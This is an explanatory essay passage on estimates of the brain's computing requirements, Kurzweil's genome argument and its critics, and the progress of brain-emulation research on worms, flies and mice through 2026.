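The best case for a much higher figure comes from research on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. They fed the simulated neuron random spikes through 1,278 input channels and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. They needed a network of seven layers, each 128 units wide. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Hebrew University center where the researchers work, puts this at 600 to 900 artificial neurons per real neuron.

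Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules that respond more strongly when the voltage around them is already high. Because of them, signals arriving together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times Kurzweil's figure. If the brain needs that much computation, the minority at the 1992 workshop that Vinge cited had a good point.

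But the size of the network needed depends on how well its structure suits the neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) predicted the same simulated cell's spikes just as well using a model whose memory fades slowly, like a real neuron's. The original network had about 10 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The new model had about 53,000, and a version that first adds up the signals on each branch had about 8,000. At two operations per parameter each millisecond, as in Carlsmith's calculation, the estimate for the whole brain falls from 2 × 10^21 operations per second to about 10^19 with the first model and 1.6 × 10^18 with the second. Better modeling thus lowered the estimate by about three orders of magnitude in three years, and nobody has shown that 8,000 parameters is the minimum.

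Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical one. The cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a few inputs each. Counting only the cortex lowers the figure for the smallest model to about 2.6 × 10^17, not far above the top of Carlsmith's range.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the study and now runs Anthropic, suggested a reason dendrites might add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated operation worth 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own such operation before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP. The branches make the neuron more capable with 11% more computation. However, this compares models that recalculate everything at every step.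 Carlsmith's main estimate counts operations only when spikes arrive. If the branches need updating every millisecond even when no spikes arrive, they could raise that estimate a hundredfold or more.

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can perform at most about 10^22 irreversible operations a second. The figure of 2 × 10^21 is within a factor of ten of this limit, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons use 100,000 to 100 million times more energy than the minimum, so the brain itself probably performs far fewer than 10^21 operations a second. A digital computer might still need that many to imitate it, just as meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, although a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work.

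### Estimates since 2020

Research on dendrites has continued to support higher estimates of the brain's computation. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, artificial networks of a given size predict the behavior of human neurons less accurately than that of rat neurons, because human dendrites are larger, branch in more complicated ways and respond more sharply to signals that arrive together. In July, Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) announced a full paper on this difference. In August, Scientific American reported experiments suggesting that dendrites in living animals compute on their own. Some kept traces of past activity or became active before the cell body did.

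Beniaguev and his co-authors had proposed testing their idea directly by teaching a single neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), from the same laboratories, argues that one cortical neuron can serve as a general-purpose computing unit, and that it does much worse without its dendrites. The paper's predictions still need testing in living brains. A neuron might also do far more in a laboratory exercise than it normally does in the brain.

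Recent estimates of the whole brain's computation vary with their assumptions. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, which gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This calculation assumes that neurons fire at their maximum possible rate, about a thousand times the average that the brain's energy supply allows. A second method in the paper gives 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses Kurzweil's old figure of 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and notes that including dendrites would raise it by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15.

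The last column of the table below gives the price of AI chips with the required peak speed at the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10^16 | $114,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10^17 | $1.1 million |
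| Spieler and colleagues' models, for 10^11 neurons | 1.6 × 10^18 to 10^19 | $18 million to $114 million |
| Kurzweil, neuron-level detail | 10^19 | $114 million |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, for 10^11 neurons | 2 × 10^21 | $23 billion |

Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 is in the upper half of Carlsmith's main range, so on this evidence he did not clearly underestimate the brain's computation and may even have overestimated it. The argument that his estimate is too low depends on how much computation dendrites do. They could quite possibly make it too low by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but a factor of a billion is very hard to believe.

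### What an underestimate costs in years

In 2000 Kurzweil told Rothstein that an error by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of nine years, a factor of a million seventeen years, and a factor of a billion twenty-six years. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so these delays imply that price-performance doubles roughly every ten or eleven months.

His 2005 curve gives similar answers. It reaches 10^16 cps for $1,000, his point of hardware parity, near the end of 2022. If the brain needs a thousand times as much computation, parity moves to about 2032. A million times as much moves it to 2039, and a billion times to 2046. Each further factor of a thousand delays parity by less than the one before (8.6 years, then 7.8, then 7.1), because the curve's doubling time shrinks from 0.91 years at the start of this period to 0.68 at the end.

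With a fixed doubling time, each factor of a thousand costs the same:

| Brain underestimated by | Kurzweil in 2000 | His 2005 curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | 8.6 years | 10 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| A million | 17 years | 16.4 years | 20 years | 34 years | 50 years |
| A billion | 26 years | 23.5 years | 30 years | 51 years | 75 years |

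The last two columns use Epoch AI's latest estimate and roughly the long-run average for 32-bit calculations. At those rates, the delays are two to three times as long as those Kurzweil gave Rothstein. His reply depends on doubling times falling below one year and continuing to fall.

These delays apply to a machine that costs $1,000. Companies can pay far more, so the delays matter less for Kurzweil's date for human-level AI than for his 2045 forecast. Even at 2 × 10^21 cps, the chips would cost less than half of what companies spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

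However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, rather than the speed of calculation. Moravec estimated that the brain's 10^14 synapses hold about one byte each. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 16-bit calculations a second and has 192 billion bytes of memory. About five of them would supply Kurzweil's 10^16 cps, but holding Moravec's 10^14 bytes would take about 520.

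If the bottleneck is the rate at which chips fetch data from memory, which doubles per dollar only about every nine years, a thousandfold underestimate would make a forecast about ninety years too early.

### Fifty million bytes

Kurzweil had another answer to people who called the brain too complex, which was that its design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. The argument has four steps:

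1. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. The genome is very repetitive, so lossless compression can shrink it to about 50 million bytes. (In 2006 Kurzweil gave a range of 30 to 100 million.)
3. About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.
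4. The brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that produces it.

The compression in the second step is doubtful. DNA compression programs rarely shrink a single human genome by much more than a fifth, which leaves over 600 million bytes. A better argument for Kurzweil's number is that natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, or 80 million bytes, and the rest may not matter much. The exact figure matters little, because even the uncompressed genome's 800 million bytes is tiny compared with the information in a finished brain.

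According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one of those neurons takes 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would fill about 460 trillion bytes, more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise finds a gap of at least six orders of magnitude and concludes that the genome must contain general rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. Moravec wrote in 1998 that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons, but that a human genome is too small to do this for a human brain.

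Kurzweil was right that the genome contains a description far shorter than a diagram of the brain, but his critics denied that this made the brain simple.

### What the genome leaves out

In August 2010 the press reported that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, and had supported this with the argument about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied at once in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He wrote that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, and that the brain emerges only as billions of cells use them, responding to each other and to their surroundings. In his terms, the genome is the data and the organism's development is the program. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Nobody can tell from those bytes what RHEB does, so biologists had to find out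 by experiment how it interacts with other proteins to control cell growth.

Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had proposed reverse-engineering the brain by studying it directly, not by working from its genome. He said he had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design is less complex than some theorists believe, since the genome limits how much information a brain contains before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), accepted that correction. It rebuts part of Myers's criticism, including the complaint that Kurzweil would have to simulate every protein. However, Kurzweil had written in 2006 that the genome contains the brain's design, and Myers was entitled to challenge that claim.

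Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it if later events add information. He wrote that one cannot learn how much information Microsoft Word contains by counting the transistors in an Intel processor.

That is true of processors because the information in Word came from programmers. Whether the comparison works for brains depends on how much of their design comes from outside the genome, and there are several possible sources.

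Myers emphasized interactions between cells, but they are the weakest candidate for a source of additional design information. One standard measure of the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, the digits of pi contain very little information, no matter how many are calculated. If the genome and the laws of chemistry determine how cells interact, the interactions can produce a very elaborate brain without adding any information to its design, though they do add computation. Simulating a brain's growth molecule by molecule would take vastly more calculations than running the finished brain, so using the short description directly would require far more computing power. A full description would also have to cover the fertilized egg, which already contains working machinery.

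Chance is another source of the brain's detail. Myers pointed out that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But identical twins have the same genome and differently wired brains, and both brains work, so someone building a working brain could choose many of these details at random. To copy a particular person, the builder would need that person's own connections, as Myers noted, and the information required would be hundreds of trillions of bytes.

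The senses are the strongest candidate, and Novella built his case on them. He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, binocular vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina sends the brain about 20 million bits a second. At that rate, a baby's eye sends as much information in 20 seconds as Kurzweil estimated the compressed genome contains, although much of what the eye sends is repetitive and the brain keeps only a little.

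Still, a brain can need an input without getting any of its design from it, just as a seed needs water that contains no plan of a tree. A child's visual cortex needs ordinary light and objects, which almost any home supplies. Language does add information, because a child who grows up in Japan learns thousands of words that no genome contains. A machine would have to learn a language too, and people can teach it. Kurzweil's limit therefore holds reasonably well for a newborn brain that is able to learn, but fails badly for an adult brain with everything it has learned.

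Kurzweil also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive. By his account, the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Novella agreed about the repetition but said each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. He thought areas with a regular structure, such as the primary visual cortex, were the easiest to understand and a poor guide to the areas that handle abstract thought.

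The genome is too small to hold separate instructions for each of the cortex's billion modules. Even one byte per module would take a billion bytes, more than the whole uncompressed genome. The patterns Novella described must therefore come from general rules, from chance or from learning. That supports Kurzweil's claim that the inherited design is compact, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the rules soon. Novella's view was closer to Myers's, but he thought Myers had been too harsh, and he expected people to build an artificial brain eventually.

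### Why a short description can be hard to find

Researchers have since tested whether a small set of rules can produce a capable network. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network, representing the genome, generates the connections of a larger one. The larger networks did as well on two simple tasks as networks trained directly, and their connections were far more compressible. This supports the idea that a good design can have a short description. But the researchers had to train the small network to find that description, and the tasks were much easier than what a child does.

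The length of a description is a poor guide to how long it takes to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet nobody can find one by guessing, because there are about 3 × 10^38 possibilities and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. There are 2^200,000,000 possible descriptions 25 million bytes long. Any practical search therefore needs feedback from partial success, as evolution had when slightly better brains helped animals survive.

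Studying a finished system can reveal less about how it works than one would expect. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors. They could observe and alter any part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. Their methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information or recover the short, complete description that engineers already had.

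The genome, the description that nature already uses, is also hard to interpret. In 2010 Myers predicted that by 2020 no one would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete account of what the protein does. He said biologists could not even work out from a protein's sequence how it folds. Late in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the folding problem by predicting the shapes of most proteins accurately. But a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a cell, so Myers's prediction was right.

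People can also search for a design automatically by training a network, and the difficulty of the search then depends on computation again. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so simulating a brain from birth to age thirty at Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second would take about 10^25 calculations. Nobody knows how many unsuccessful designs a search would have to train this way before it found one that worked.

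## The argument that the brain must be understood first

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, argued that the singularity would not arrive by 2045 because nobody would understand the brain well enough by then. Allen had paid for a good deal of brain research himself, through an institute he founded in Seattle in 2003. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, objected mainly to Kurzweil's expectations about software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) reconstructs their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

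1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain well enough by 2045, because discoveries come irregularly and each one reveals further complexity.
4. Nobody will be able to copy a brain by 2045, because a scan does not show how the parts behave.
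5. Nobody will build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research is far from that goal and meets the same obstacles.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it requires all three routes to fail. The fifth premise does not depend on brain science. People who reject it often point out that engineers built airplanes without copying birds, a comparison that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* discusses. Nobody in the dispute denies the first premise. Kurzweil himself said, in an interview published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, that without the software we would just have very fast calculators.

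Allen and Greaves also forecast that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near". This was 89 years ahead, more than twice the horizon of Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2045. The five premises do not support it, since they cover only the period up to 2045. If brain science moves in unpredictable leaps, its state in 2100 should be even harder to foresee than its state in 2045.

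### Unpredictable discoveries

Allen and Greaves thought that important discoveries about the brain arrive irregularly. Their examples included long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use) and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganize itself). Such discoveries occasionally make researchers rethink what they thought was settled.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He then compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of a single molecule but the pressure and temperature of the whole follow simple laws. He argued that individual research projects are just as unpredictable, yet their combined progress follows a smooth curve.

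The comparison works for quantities that add up many small contributions. If each of 10,000 projects has a one-in-ten chance of success, about 1,000 will succeed, and the total will rarely be off by more than 60. The price of computing is plausibly such a quantity. But suppose that understanding the brain depends on three great ideas that must be found in order, with a 5% chance each year of finding the next one. The average wait for all three is then sixty years, and the smooth curve doesn't help predict when they will come. There is still about a one-in-four chance that all three come between 2011 and 2045. Irregular discovery is therefore a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's precision, but it doesn't justify Allen and Greaves in being confident that his date is too early.

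### The complexity brake and the artificial pancreas

Their other reason was the complexity brake, the claim that a natural system gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. They argued that researchers need increasingly specialized knowledge to describe the system and increasingly complicated theories to explain it. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves said that researchers keep finding more variation among the brain's neurons as they look more closely. They believed that evolution had refined each structure in the brain for its own job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

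The brake resembles the falling research productivity that economists have measured in other fields, but Allen and Greaves offered no measurement of it.

Kurzweil replied that his critics were focusing on details and overlooking how the whole works. An engineer replacing a pancreas does not have to simulate every part of every cell. It is enough to understand how one insulin-producing cell responds to blood sugar, reduce that to a rule, and apply the rule to the whole organ. Companies were already testing artificial pancreases that worked this way, and in 2016 American regulators approved the first one that adjusts a patient's insulin automatically.

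The example shows that a machine can take over an organ's function without copying its biology. But physiologists already knew that the goal of the insulin-producing cells was to keep blood sugar within a certain range. The goal of the parts of the brain used to plan a holiday or follow an argument can't be stated so simply. The device also replaces only one function of the pancreas, which makes digestive enzymes too, and patients still have to enter when they eat.

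Kurzweil admitted that the brain is more varied than the pancreas but repeated his reply that its structure is highly repetitive. Research on the fruit fly has since given this reply some support. The fly's visual system consists of columns of similar circuits. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Lappalainen and colleagues used detailed maps of a small region to build a model of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They trained the model to detect movement in video, and its neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions, as experimenters had already found in real flies. Repetition saved a great deal of work in this case, but it may save less in the less regular areas that Novella had in mind.

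### More data, but how much more insight?

Three months before Allen and Greaves, the neurobiologist David Linden made a similar objection in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He agreed with Kurzweil that the mind resides in the nervous system and that the tools for studying it were improving exponentially. But he argued that understanding was growing only linearly while data grew exponentially, and that Kurzweil's timetable required a "miracle" in the 2020s to turn the data into understanding.

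Both men used the human genome as an example. Kurzweil compared brain research to the genome project at an early stage, when sequencing was speeding up exponentially but most of the work lay ahead. Linden pointed out that when the project finished, biologists learned that people have fewer genes than expected, with more complicated regulation, but nobody could tell from the sequence how a fertilized egg becomes a newborn. He thought the deeper discoveries in genetics, such as how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, had mostly come from slow work in small laboratories.

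Robin Hanson, Vinge's opponent in 1998, replied on his blog Overcoming Bias that linear progress also reaches its goal, so Linden should say how far brain science had come. If researchers were 20% of the way there and covered another 5% each decade, they would need 160 more years. Linden's article gives no such figures. Linden expected scientists to understand the brain eventually, but thought that uploading minds in the 2020s or 2030s was too optimistic.

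Linden's objection to Kurzweil's nanobots was stronger. Kurzweil expected these robots, each seven microns wide, to enter the brain through its capillaries by the late 2020s. Each would be about half as wide as the body of a typical neuron. Linden asked readers to imagine driving a Volkswagen across a parking lot full of SUVs half an inch apart, with vital cables running through the gaps. The robot would also need a power source and a way to escape the brain's immune cells. Nobody had such a device by December 2026. These obstacles are a serious problem for Kurzweil's plans to put people into virtual reality, but less so for human-level AI, because researchers can map dead brains slice by slice.

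In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, his 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, John Horgan had also objected that neuroscientists did not know the neural code, the rules by which patterns of spikes represent perceptions, memories and decisions. Biologists cracked the genetic code in the 1960s, and nearly all living things share it. But Horgan thought the brain might use many codes, which might differ between people and change as they learn. That would make a person's memories very hard to read. It would be less of an obstacle to copying a brain, since an accurate copy would use the right code even if nobody had cracked it.

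AI Impacts thought that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to show that progress was too slow, and that settling the question would take comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. It had much the same complaint about Kurzweil's account of software. Some measures now exist. The doubling and halving times below follow from figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give:

| Quantity | Change | Time to double or halve |
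|---|---|---|
| Brain activity that researchers can record at once (neurons × readings per second) | Up about 100-fold, 2008 to 2025 | 2.6 years |
| Cost of mapping one neuron and its connections | From $16,500 to about $100, 1986 to 2025 | 5.3 years |
| Human labor per mapped fly neuron | From 11.2 hours to 19 minutes, 2018 to 2021 | 7 months |

Kurzweil was right that brain data would grow exponentially, although recording has improved much more slowly than the yearly doubling he claimed for brain scanners. But Linden never disputed that data were growing.

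A study of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, comes closer to measuring what researchers get from their data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take thirty times as much data, or about 8,400 worms, based on how the errors shrank as they added data.

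By that estimate, thirty times the data gives a prediction nine times as long, so doubling the length takes nearly three times the data. This slows progress, but much less than in Linden's account. If the amount of data doubled every 2.6 years, the length of a good prediction would double about every four years, which is still exponential. The estimate comes from one kind of model and one small animal, and predicting what a worm's neurons will do does not explain them. But neither side had this kind of evidence in 2011.

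### Copying a brain without understanding it

Allen and Greaves argued that the second route, copying the brain, would not avoid the complexity brake, although it seems to. In an analogy quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. They added that hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons had all shown the need for "a vast amount of knowledge" about what the neurons do for the animal.

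Hanson called this argument confused in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* (Overcoming Bias). He wrote that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly whether or not its makers understood flight. People need to understand a system only to know which details they can leave out. Similarly, anyone can replay a filmed scene without understanding it. Cannon (2011) made the same point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, writing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

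In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil said he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to use the brain's methods in AI. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that understanding was necessary but disagreed about how much it would take.

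Copying the brain without understanding it, as Hanson suggests, could take far more computing power than Kurzweil estimates. His figure of 10^16 calculations per second assumes a program that omits unnecessary detail, but someone who doesn't know which details are unnecessary has to include them all. Zanichelli and colleagues' range for whole-brain emulation extends to 10^30, and tracking single molecules would take far more. Copying without understanding might therefore be possible in principle but arrive decades after Kurzweil's dates. Hanson was thinking of a century of hardware progress.

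A film records everything the viewer needs, but a map of a brain's wiring does not record how each cell responds to its inputs. Hanson conceded to Allen and Greaves that an emulation needs good models of those responses, and denied only that it needs a theory of how billions of cells together produce perception or thought. Failed attempts at brain simulation can help decide between them. Failures due mainly to a lack of cell measurements favor Hanson, while those that occur even with good measurements favor Allen and Greaves.

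### Markram's ten years

The best-known forecast of a copied brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

The hologram did not appear in 2019. In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. By 2024 it had a model of 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, covering 36 cubic millimeters. The larger model has about 2% as many neurons as a rat's brain, and about one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

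The 2024 model reproduces a good deal of physiology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its spontaneous activity is comparable to that of a living rat, and it responds to simulated whisker movements within milliseconds, much as real cortex does. By silencing chosen neurons, the researchers reproduced the results of similar experiments on animals. But the model has no body and reproduces no behavior. Its builders also had to infer most of the wiring. They placed simulated neurons in a volume, connected them where their branches came close, and pruned the connections until their density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac and other critics objected that a model built this way can look realistic without having the right circuits.

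In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management, and the following year Markram lost his leading role. The project ended in September 2023 without producing a simulated human brain, after spending about €600 million. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform for neuroscience, new brain-inspired computers, and personalized models that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations.

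Markram's projects failed mainly because they lacked data on how neurons connect and behave, not because their models were too small. Between 2015 and 2024 the number of neurons in Blue Brain's models doubled about every fifteen months, and at that pace a model would match the human brain's count in about 2042. Other groups, using much simpler neurons, have already run simulations that approach human scale. In November 2009 IBM announced one with more neurons than a cat's cortex, and Markram publicly called the comparison a hoax because nothing in the simulation worked like a cat's brain. He was right that a neuron count means little, but that objection also applies to his own forecast.

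### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

Researchers have had a map of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them since 1986. John White and his colleagues spent about fifteen years making this map, the first connectome of any nervous system. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand, with colored pens, through printed microscope images of several worms. The map shows about 5,000 synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that carry current directly between cells.

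A real worm crawls, reverses, searches for food, follows chemicals and temperatures, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can do basic crawling. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its nervous system drives its muscles but receives no feedback from its body. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues added that feedback in BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Their worm moves toward food in a realistic zigzag but does not yet do anything else. They also had to adjust its synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

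The worm's wiring diagram has been complete for four decades, but it leaves out much of what matters, so the poor results so far support Allen and Greaves less than they first seem to. The diagram does not show how strong a synapse is, and often does not show whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. They found that signals often took routes that the wiring would not predict. One reason is that the worm's neurons also communicate by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which reach cells they have no synapse with. Other researchers have matched 461 pairs of these peptides and their receptors, but simulations still leave them out. Nobody has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once either, partly because the animal keeps bending.

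Most of these gaps are missing measurements, which favors Hanson's view. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed to fill them by working out how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, a large but finite project that they thought would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain its slow progress.

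### One fly, one adjustable number

Researchers have had better results with the fruit fly than with the worm, although the fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the computer's tracing took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a simulation in about the simplest way possible. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and all the neurons have the same properties. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses, made positive or negative depending on which chemical the neuron releases, as predicted by another program. The researchers adjusted only one number, which multiplies all the strengths. They set it so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar sensors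 would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then activated other sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. The model also suggested that a little-known group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments supported this.

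This is the best evidence so far against Allen and Greaves's claim about copying, that effective simulations had proved impossible without vast knowledge of what neurons do. Here, the wiring and one adjustable number were enough to predict how two circuits work. However, the simulated neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, they cannot learn, and the model leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuropeptides. The researchers also knew which neurons sense sugar and which one moves the mouthparts because biologists had spent years studying that circuit, and nobody has comparable knowledge for most of what a fly does.

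Simulations of the fly did better than those of the worm because fly neurons mostly communicate in spikes, which simple models handle well, whereas many worm neurons use graded voltages. Flies are also so similar to each other that one animal's wiring is a good guide to another's. The number of parts in a nervous system is evidently a poor measure of how hard it is to copy.

### A fly in a virtual body

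In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected his model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the company's video of a fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons in the model, activity spreads through the connectome, and the output moves the body.

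The last step, from brain to body, is the weakest. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that only a few neurons carry commands from the brain to the body: two types control turning, one sets the forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts. The scanned brain had no body attached, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the company linked the brain's signals to movement patterns from the body model. The simulated brain can therefore signal a turn, but the body model coordinates the six legs. Cuarto Poder also credits the virtual fly with 91% accuracy in reproducing behavior, but that figure comes from Shiu's earlier predictions, which involved no body. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released its code for the brain but not the new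 code that connects it to the body.

An experiment from the University of Washington shows that a simulated animal's realistic walk proves little about its simulated brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues gave a simulated fly's body the connectome of a worm. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's network, and an artificial neural network learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The creature walked very realistically, but the trained network produced the walk, since a worm has no legs and its wiring contains nothing about walking. Another group's virtual fly has no connectome, yet it walks and flies, making the same rapid turns as a real fly.

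Zanichelli and colleagues would call all of these simulations. They use the word "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes produce its behavior. No current model meets their minimum standard for emulation, which includes learning, detailed neurons and the interacting chemical signals of a real brain.

Later in 2026, hobbyists popularized a newer connectome, from a male fly, that includes the nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, which Eon's map lacked. Videos appeared of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the ones whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song, barely used its eyes and could not play any other song.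 Mineault wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly and that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

### From a cubic millimeter to a mouse

For mammals, even the wiring maps are mostly missing. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, its researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. This rare pairing lets researchers test how well wiring predicts activity. But by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of the neurons' output fibers, and no model built from mouse wiring behaves like a mouse.

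Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse's brain, with its 70 million neurons, by about March 2028. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the best electron microscopes working in parallel, and that the images would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Eon's date is not credible unless the company infers most of the wiring, as Blue Brain did.

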